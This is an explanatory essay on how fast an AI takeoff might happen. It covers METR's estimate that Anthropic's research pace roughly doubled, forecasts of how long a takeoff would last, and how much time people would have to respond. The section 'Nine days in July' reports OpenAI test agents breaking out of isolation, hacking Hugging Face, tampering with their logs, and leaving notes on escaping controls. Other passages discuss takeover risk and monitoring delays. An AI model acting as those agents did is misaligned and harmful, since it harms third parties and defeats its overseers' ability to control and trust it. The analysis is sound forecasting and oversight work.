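The earliest figures measured how much people got done rather than how fast the models improved. For example, Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

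In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report as evidence that Claude could not yet automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

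Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited the June figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. Another of those figures came from a recurring test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic's real training runs probably have much less room for improvement, since its engineers have already spent years optimizing them.

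Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold, which the company would cross if AI doubled its pace of research progress. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this speedup directly in its August risk report and found it to be less than a doubling, but was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

METR also read a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed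 that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase doesn't measure the speed of research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work and finish it no sooner than people would have.

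Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research also rose during the autumn, but they stayed below a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times in its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic later put it at about 1.7 times in the document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

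### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

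METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the later rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The final judgement, "around twice", also drew on the interviews and other internal data. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project came to accept the doubling. They had reason to be sceptical at first, because progress usually gets harder and depends on growing amounts of compute. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require some other input to have grown very fast.

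The result depends a good deal on which models are included. Much of the evidence comes from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the acceleration was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

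METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real ability.

The kind of task the index covers raises a similar difficulty. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned the acceleration may apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade, not to "messy" ones. For example, a program can quickly check whether new code gives the right output, but can't easily check whether a research group has chosen a worthwhile problem. But METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes underestimated how fast AI's real-world effects were growing.

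### Was AI the cause?

Developers can improve their models faster by training them with more compute. But training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up. METR looked at Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that training compute was not the cause.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without the extra help from AI. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This slightly understates AI's total effect, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. METR also thinks that other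 causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Informal staff polls gave a much larger figure. In October, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall pace.

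Even if the employees were right, Amdahl's law could explain why the company sped up by much less. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, research overall goes about twice as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2 times. To go faster than that, Anthropic would have to speed up the remaining work too, or find a way to do without it.

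Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Garicano and Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of it came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. Training compute is only one of a laboratory's costs, and the others include experiments, data, staff and running AI systems as research assistants. If a company spends ten times as much on running Claude and its research goes faster as a result, both spending and AI have contributed.

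The distinction still matters for a takeoff, because if every increase in speed requires a larger budget, progress will slow when the budget stops growing.

Part of the acceleration may also have been a one-time jump when Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of that model, suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with more compute than the trend implied, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more closely to its own tests. METR's finding about training compute weakens the first suggestion, but METR's evidence isn't public.

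dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by scores rising 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, the newest models still show an acceleration, but not quite a doubling.

Progress in the best publicly released models has not sped up in the same way, since their scores on Epoch AI's index have stayed close to the earlier trend. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Anthropic could have doubled its pace without the whole field doing so. Unreleased models are another possible explanation, since they affect METR's estimate but don't appear in the public record.

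### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

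Naam calls the removals irresponsible because Anthropic itself says AI will soon double the company's pace of progress. He points out that OpenAI has published far more detailed data than Anthropic on how well AI does its research tasks.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This would increase the risk that METR was investigating. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

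His concern is reasonable if the missing pages describe particular research methods. It applies less clearly to summary figures, such as how fast Anthropic's research budget has grown. Publishing those figures would help settle the dispute over spending without showing a competitor how to train a model.

The removals also make it hard to judge whether the acceleration can continue. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects more of the work to pile up while researchers wait for computers to test their ideas. METR saw no evidence that shortages of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis.

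### Sixteen-minute tasks

Naam already thought in September that AI was helping to improve itself, but he also thought that companies needed exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same pace, and that better AI might be one of those resources. AI could therefore do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration at the time.

In November he added evidence about the length of the tasks that AI can do alone. METR measures this with a metric called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. By this measure, Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people about four hours.

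The figures are much lower inside the companies. Naam uses data that OpenAI published in September and November, and similar data from Google DeepMind's announcement of its Gemini 4 Argon model. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already higher than the company's own, because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools.

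Others had used scores on the Capabilities Index to estimate METR's time horizon for newer models. Their estimates are 33 times the real task length at OpenAI and 41 times the real length at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated it by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the tests, which favour clearly defined tasks because a machine has to grade the answers.

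A large gap can close quickly if the real tasks are lengthening at the same exponential rate. For the models METR tested, the time horizon doubled with about every five points gained on the index. The best public models have recently gained 16 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months, so a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress. But Naam finds that the real tasks at OpenAI lengthened far more slowly from June to October than expected from METR's earlier trend, and the gap will widen if this continues. However, these data cover only four months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder or messier work as it improves.

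METR's report challenges two of Naam's points. Naam saw no acceleration in the industry's data in September, but METR found one at Anthropic, with no strong sign of diminishing returns there. But the report doesn't show that Anthropic's AI can do long research projects alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous work. METR also shares Naam's concern that tests with clear answers may exaggerate progress.

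An AI that can manage only short tasks can still speed up research a great deal. A researcher might give it fifty small jobs in a day, quickly reject the failures and use the rest. Without a person to catch the failures, they add up. If a day's research consisted of 30 tasks of 16 minutes each, all of which had to succeed, an AI with an 80% success rate per task would finish the day without a mistake about once in 800 attempts. A good model can catch some of its own mistakes, so its real chances would be better. But reporting on OpenAI's longer tasks suggests that people are still needed. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

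Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report. He sees it as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress, and expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics. The OpenAI and Google data, however, suggest that much of that research will be harder to hand over to AI.

### From twice as fast to overnight

If METR is right about the cause, AI's contribution to AI research is a real feedback effect. The staff polls have weaknesses, but they suggest that newer models help more than older ones did. The loop may still be too weak to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is meant to test whether it is strong enough.

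A doubled pace is also far from an overnight takeoff. At twice the old speed, a 12-hour night produces what used to take a day. Fitting a year of the old progress into that night would require a 730-fold speed-up, which is about eight and a half more doublings.

The table assumes a takeoff needs ten years of progress at the old pace. It shows how long that progress would take if the pace started at today's doubled rate and kept doubling at regular intervals.

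| How often the pace doubles again | Time to make ten years of the old progress |
|---|---|
| Never | 5 years |
| Every year | 26 months |
| Every 3 months | 12 months |
| Every month | 5.4 months |
| Every week | 7.5 weeks |
| Every day | 10 days |
| Every hour | 15 hours |

For a takeoff to finish within 12 hours, the pace would have to double about every 47 minutes. METR has observed only one doubling, between two periods whose midpoints are a little over a year apart. One doubling isn't enough to show whether the next will take a month, a year or a decade, though METR did see hints that some growth rates had recently risen further.

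If the pace did double every year, a year's progress at the old pace would fit into one night after about eight and a half years. By then Anthropic would have made about a thousand years of progress at the old pace. Unless superintelligence is further away than that, the takeoff would already be over. Steady acceleration of this kind would therefore lead to a takeoff over years rather than overnight.

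Anthropic's unreleased models also give some idea of how long a round of improvement takes. The three finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Work on them may have overlapped, so each round could have taken longer than the gaps between those dates. dprkay suspects that one of the three, and an early version of another, were different stages of models Anthropic had already released, which would make them less than full rounds. Ord's condition for an asymptote requires rounds to get shorter, but a doubled pace doesn't show that they are, because each round may have become more productive instead.

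## How long do forecasters expect a takeoff to last?

Most forecasters who have estimated how long a takeoff would last expect between a few months and a few years. Few such estimates exist, because most AI forecasts are about when some kind of AI will arrive.

The time between a group's central forecast dates for two milestones may differ from its central estimate of how long the step between them will take. For example, 一色 (Isshiki, 2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives two central dates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo: May 2031 for AI that can do nearly all of a company's programming, and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates are three years and two months apart.

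The gap between the median dates for two milestones can differ from the median time between them. Suppose three futures are equally likely. AI takes over programming in 2028 and superintelligence follows in 2038, or the dates are 2030 and 2031, or they are 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2030 for programming and 2038 for superintelligence, which are eight years apart. But in two of the three futures, superintelligence follows after one year.

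### From a fifth of all jobs to superintelligence

In January 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a compute-based model of takeoff. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. "Could" refers only to the AI's ability, and even a very clever AI would also need a robot body to do plumbing.

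Almost all of those three years come before the takeoff itself, because AI doesn't reach human level in everything until the end. Davidson's best guess was that AI would then take 1 to 12 months to go from doing practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional to doing them far better than people.

The three-year figure depends largely on how far apart the 20% and 100% levels are. Davidson thought the 100% level might need anywhere from 10 times to a billion times as much effective compute as the 20% level, with about 10,000 times the most likely. He expected the compute of the largest models to grow roughly tenfold a year for a while. At that pace alone, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years, and the full range would be one to nine years. In his model, more investment and help from AI shorten that time.

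For the last step, what matters most is how well research divides among many workers. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, a doubling costs 40,000 years of work. Suppose it costs 100 times more by the time AI reaches human level, or four million years of work, and a company can run 100 million copies of the AI. The copies would finish in about two weeks if the work divided perfectly. (The original calculation says about a month.)

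But 100 million researchers is 5,000 times as many as before. If they got in one another's way so much that research went only 71 times faster (the square root of 5,000), the same doubling would take 2.8 years.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, tried changing the model's inputs. Most single changes moved the date of human-level AI but still produced an explosion. He could remove the explosion by assuming that extra workers hardly help, or that the tasks AI can't do delay everything else. The model's "conservative" settings, which combine several cautious assumptions, also removed it, even after he reset those two inputs to their usual values.

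Davidson's model originally put human-level AI in the early 2040s, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). His estimate of the takeoff's length could still be right despite the decade-long error in the start date, but nobody has yet been able to check it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing estimates

The best-known short forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and several others published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents substantially speed up AI research by the middle of 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. The takeoff therefore lasts about six months, although a single scenario doesn't show how uncertain its writers were.

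In December 2025 the group published a model that covers a range of outcomes. It has three stages:

1. AI takes over all the programming at an AI company.
2. AI matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to study, picking experiments and learning from them. Human researchers are then obsolete.
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or gets stuck.

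The model defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 130, a superintelligence would score 190. This is a much less demanding definition than Bostrom's, which requires a machine to exceed the combined intellect of humanity.

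In some of the model's simulations, the third stage takes months. In others, the explosion fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies add more compute. The fastest cases usually happen when improvements in research taste alone can make each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last. That requires taste to improve faster than good ideas get harder to find. Better programming matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

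This focus on taste sets the model apart from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which relies mainly on trends in efficiency.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, published his odds for how long it would take to get from automated programming to superintelligence. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that it would take less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. He then raised these to 30% and 60% to reflect his own judgement, which moved the median from more than three years to about two.

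Most of the change came from the effect of AI on chip design and manufacturing, and on the economy in general, which the model leaves out. AI would speed these up too, and better hardware might restart a stalled software explosion. Lifland also thought that companies with a vast supply of automated researchers would turn to ideas that need fewer experiments.

The odds depend heavily on judgement because only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo called it the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

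In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led to a larger shift. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous central date was about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

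These are start dates, but they also give some indication of length. The forecasters evidently think AI could take over AI research and match experts in every other field within the same calendar year. That would be only the start of the takeoff, since matching the best experts is still well short of superintelligence.

The November update also includes an estimate for the whole takeoff. In a simple model of Davidson's, reaching superintelligence takes about a year if better software is enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips. That condition is still disputed, and assuming it leaves the slower cases out of the forecast.

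### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of slow takeoff, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that there was "something like maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview and paraphrases Christiano as saying that AI could make ten years of progress in one.

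In 2018 Christiano claimed that weaker AI would make world output double in four years before it first doubled in one. He now gives a one-in-three chance to a future that leaves almost no time for that slower doubling, because world output still grows by only about 3% a year. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his test, but it could still count as slow if factories took several years to catch up.

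Christiano's argument for gradual progress has changed less than his expectations about its pace. He still describes AI taking over more and more of the work of improving AI, which doesn't require the sudden discovery of a new kind of machine. He told Patel that his clearest mistake had been to expect slower progress, especially in these technologies. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing.

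Christiano's warnings about AI takeover differ from forecasts of takeoff. In the first of three public lectures that month, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover, he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. That could happen early in a takeoff or years after it ended. He added that no quantitative model supports such figures, so any number is somebody's opinion.

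BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said in the second lecture that he saw no evidence AI progress would slow within four years. He said self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration".

Patel also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027. He believes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. But because he counts AI as superintelligent once it is at least as good as the best experts in every field, his forecast is mostly about how soon a takeoff could begin.

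He expects automated research to be fast because AI companies mainly need methods that work, even if nobody knows why they do. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many of its components were already known. A tireless AI that had read everything might find other such combinations quickly. But the right components are much easier to pick out once somebody has shown that they work, and an AI would still need to test the combinations it proposed.

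These changes of view are not independent evidence, because all three draw on METR's report. It was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project, Christiano said it changed his view more than anything else in the preceding days, and Patel cites it first. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, all three forecasts lose some support.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and called for far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article reports that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. In a separate review of the new forecasts, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at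 somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### Comparing the forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a longer forecast in August 2026. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he thinks AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and might then make four to five years of progress in one year. Superintelligence could follow in 2032 or 2033.

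The table also includes Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI.

| Forecast | Starts when | Ends when | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023, first step | AI could do 20% of jobs | AI could do all jobs | About 3 years | None given |
| Davidson, 2023, second step | AI matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI far exceeds people at them | None given | 1 to 12 months |
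| Kokotajlo and Alexander, April 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI research | Superintelligence | About 6 months | Single scenario |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Brain-like AI still seems irrelevant | Superintelligence | None given | 0 to 2 years |
| Lifland's model, December 2025 | AI does all programming at an AI company | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | The same | Superintelligence | Around 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
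| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI does all AI research | Superintelligence | About 2 years | None given |
| Davidson's simple model, November 2026 | Present-day AI | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Only if software alone is enough |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Present-day AI | Superintelligence | None given | One-third chance within 1 year |

The central estimates for Lifland and Greenblatt are rough readings of their odds and dates.

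Forecasts differ partly because they start from different points. Lifland measures from when AI can do the programming but human researchers still choose the experiments, while Greenblatt measures from when AI can do all of the research. If getting from automated programming to automated research took a year, Lifland's two-year estimate would leave only one year for the part that Greenblatt expects to take about two.

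The forecasts also depend on how much progress a takeoff involves from start to end. The next table holds the pace constant, at either the middle of Greenblatt's range or Christiano's figure.

| Progress needed, measured at the old pace | At 4.5 years of progress a year | At 10 years of progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 years | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 30 years | 6.7 years | 3 years |

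A takeoff that covers 30 years' worth of progress instead of 3 lasts ten times as long at the same pace, while doubling the pace only halves the length. Researchers have studied the pace far more than the amount of progress a takeoff would cover, for which there is hardly any evidence.

### Slower forecasts and missing ones

Ramez Naam doesn't estimate how long a takeoff would last, but he rejects the measurements behind some of the shortest forecasts. He points out that influential forecasts predict AI will do tasks in 2027 that would take people years, whereas real work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier and AI can manage only far shorter tasks there. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will take over research as early as 2027. It is weaker evidence about how long a takeoff would last after AI took over research.

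Toby Ord thinks self-improvement might speed up AI progress only temporarily. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* uses five years of progress in one year as an example of a dangerous jump, which is close to Greenblatt's pace. If the acceleration ended after that year, AI could still be decades away from superintelligence at the old pace.

In December, Lifland also gave a 40% chance that the transition to superintelligence would take more than three years or never finish. The longest estimates are older. Solomonoff's 1985 equations implied a takeoff of about two decades, and Chalmers's argument allowed for several decades.

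Surveys of AI researchers may be no fairer a guide to the length of a takeoff than the views of a few people who know one another. The AI Futures Project finds no consensus among experts and little sign that most have thought deeply about the subject. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for one definition of human-level AI and 2116 for another. Their answers also changed a great deal depending on whether they were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. If wording can move the forecast start date by decades, a survey's median answer about the length of a takeoff would deserve little weight.

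In 2013 Yudkowsky gave a range of seconds to years, but he has declined to choose a length. He and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, expect the change to be sudden. According to Astral Codex Ten, they think someone might find a new kind of AI that works much better than today's, so past trends in compute would no longer matter.

### The chance of a takeoff within days

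None of the forecasts in the table gives a separate probability for a takeoff of days or less. Davidson's best guess ranges from one month up, and the AI Futures Project describes fast simulations that take months to get from automated research to superintelligence. Lifland gives 30% to all takeoffs shorter than a year and doesn't specify how much of that is for a takeoff of days.

Christiano's one-third estimate includes the time before the takeoff begins, so a takeoff that finished in October 2027 would count towards it whether it had started the day before or in January. Byrnes's shortest case takes about a week, but he doesn't say how likely it is.

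The most extreme pace in this debate comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel summarised Shulman's view as a thousand years of intellectual or social progress in about a month. That is about 12,000 times the normal pace, or 16 years of progress in a 12-hour night. Christiano called his own view "perhaps less extreme". Shulman's figure assumes the explosion is already well under way, so it doesn't cover how long AI would take to reach that pace.

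These gaps aren't evidence that forecasters think an overnight takeoff is impossible. Davidson acknowledged that his report had mostly assumed away the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's concerns. A model of how quickly today's methods might improve can't estimate the chance that somebody will find a completely different method.

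## How much time would people have to notice and respond?

If a takeoff lasted hours, people could do only what they had prepared beforehand. If it lasted months, they could improvise. If it lasted decades, they could build new institutions, test them and replace the ones that failed. Decisions that involve many people often take weeks or years even when they are urgent, so a very short takeoff would rule out most of them.

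In his 2005 slides, Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one. He thought a hard takeoff might begin so abruptly that it would be more like a natural disaster than a social or technological change, and that planning for it rationally might be impossible. It could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of a military arms race.

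He expected the warning signs to be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake. Forecasters can tell that a slope is dangerous when fresh snow lies on a weak layer, but can't predict the hour it will slide. Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake either, yet Japan's high-speed trains brake automatically when sensors detect the first tremors, often seconds before the strongest shaking. This works because engineers decided in advance what the trains should do. A plan for a hard takeoff would have to work the same way. But engineers have had many earthquakes to learn from, whereas nobody could test a takeoff plan on a real takeoff first.

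### What each speed allows

Bostrom's three classes of takeoff also differ in which responses they make feasible, as *Superintelligence 6* points out.

| Length of takeoff | What people could do | What they would have no time for |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Simple actions, mostly ones they had planned in advance | Deliberation |
| Months to years | Use existing institutions in new ways | Testing different approaches, building new systems, solving hard problems of coordination |
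| Decades to centuries | Train experts, campaign, negotiate treaties, try one policy after another | Very little |

Bostrom thought that in the fastest cases, people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. If the takeoff took days, somebody might manage a simple action, such as opening the briefcase that lets a US president order a nuclear strike. If it took months, a government that was already watching could take over a project or shut it down. In a slow takeoff, most earlier preparations would become obsolete as people found better solutions. Preparation is therefore most useful if the takeoff is fast, which is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff even if a slow one is more likely.

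With laboratories, trial methods and regulators already in place, a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine received its first approval less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. New institutions and laws take longer. The European Union's AI Act came into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it, and most of its rules were to apply later still. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count takeoffs of both days and months as fast, which makes sense if the response has to include a new law.

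*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists decisions people might have to make under this kind of pressure, such as what rights digital beings should have and who may use the resources of space. It forecasts that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

The time available also depends on the threat. Chan and colleagues think that in computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence, so defenders might keep pace. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

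A slower takeoff isn't safer in every way. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that people would probably halt a project given clear arguments that it might cause a sudden takeoff. When abilities rise gradually, researchers may take each small step without carefully weighing the risk. The guess rests on very few examples. The post also gives the main argument for a slower takeoff, which is that people could experiment with weaker AI before any AI could threaten humanity's survival. That helps only if the weaker systems go wrong in the same ways as the stronger ones.

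### Nine days in July

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly an AI company notices its own systems misbehaving. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents coordinated, got online without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai pieced together most of the following dates for Reuters in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, in the Hindustan Times, reports when OpenAI's staff found the evidence.

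| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | An agent first tries to leave its isolated test environment |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | The break-in ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has hacked it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI's staff find evidence in their logs that the agent was theirs |
| About 20 July | The two companies first discuss the incident |
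| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Much of this account comes from unnamed people. OpenAI said that it contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

If the account is right, OpenAI took at least nine days to find out, and did so only after the victim published a description of the attack. A 100-hour takeoff that began on 9 July would have ended by early on 14 July. One reason for the delay was that OpenAI often ran many tests at once, which produced more data than its staff could easily monitor.

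This was a security incident rather than a takeoff, since nothing suggests that the agents made themselves more intelligent, and the break-in lasted only about two days. OpenAI might also notice a takeoff sooner than a stray agent, because it pays close attention to how capable its models are. But these agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at that.

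People familiar with the matter told Reuters that one agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how to escape OpenAI's controls. Satter and colleagues could not establish whether this was connected to the attack. A warning sign like this is easy to miss among many others. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm.

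Measuring the speed of research takes longer than tracing an attack. METR estimates that Anthropic's research began to accelerate in about October 2025, and it published that finding 13 months later. The table shows how much progress AI would make during delays of different lengths, measured by how long the same progress would have taken at the old pace. The last column uses the pace that would fit a year of progress into a 12-hour night.

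| Delay | At twice the old pace | At 10 times | At 730 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 day | 5 days | 1 year |
| 9 days (OpenAI in July) | 18 days | 3 months | 18 years |
| 13 months (METR's finding) | 2 years | 11 years | 800 years |

At METR's estimate of Anthropic's present pace, people would still have some time to respond after a year's delay, but at 730 times the old pace, a nine-day delay could easily last longer than the takeoff.

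### Which signs to watch, and who can see them

Chan and colleagues suggest two kinds of measurement for detecting the start of an intelligence explosion, and Ord proposes a third:

- the share of AI research that AI does, which helps to show how far people still limit the pace;
- the pace of progress, such as how fast algorithms become more efficient;
- generation times, which show how many rounds of improvement could fit into a week or a night.

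Generation times would probably give the clearest warning of an overnight takeoff. If a company's main rounds shrink from three months to three weeks and then to three days, that is good reason for alarm. Ord wants the leading companies to report these times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training in which a computer checks the model's answers.

None of these measurements would reliably detect a sudden breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects, because it wouldn't depend on AI doing the research.

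Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm that an explosion is under way, or rule one out. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in a year without heading for an asymptote. Growth that fast might still alarm anyone who has to respond.

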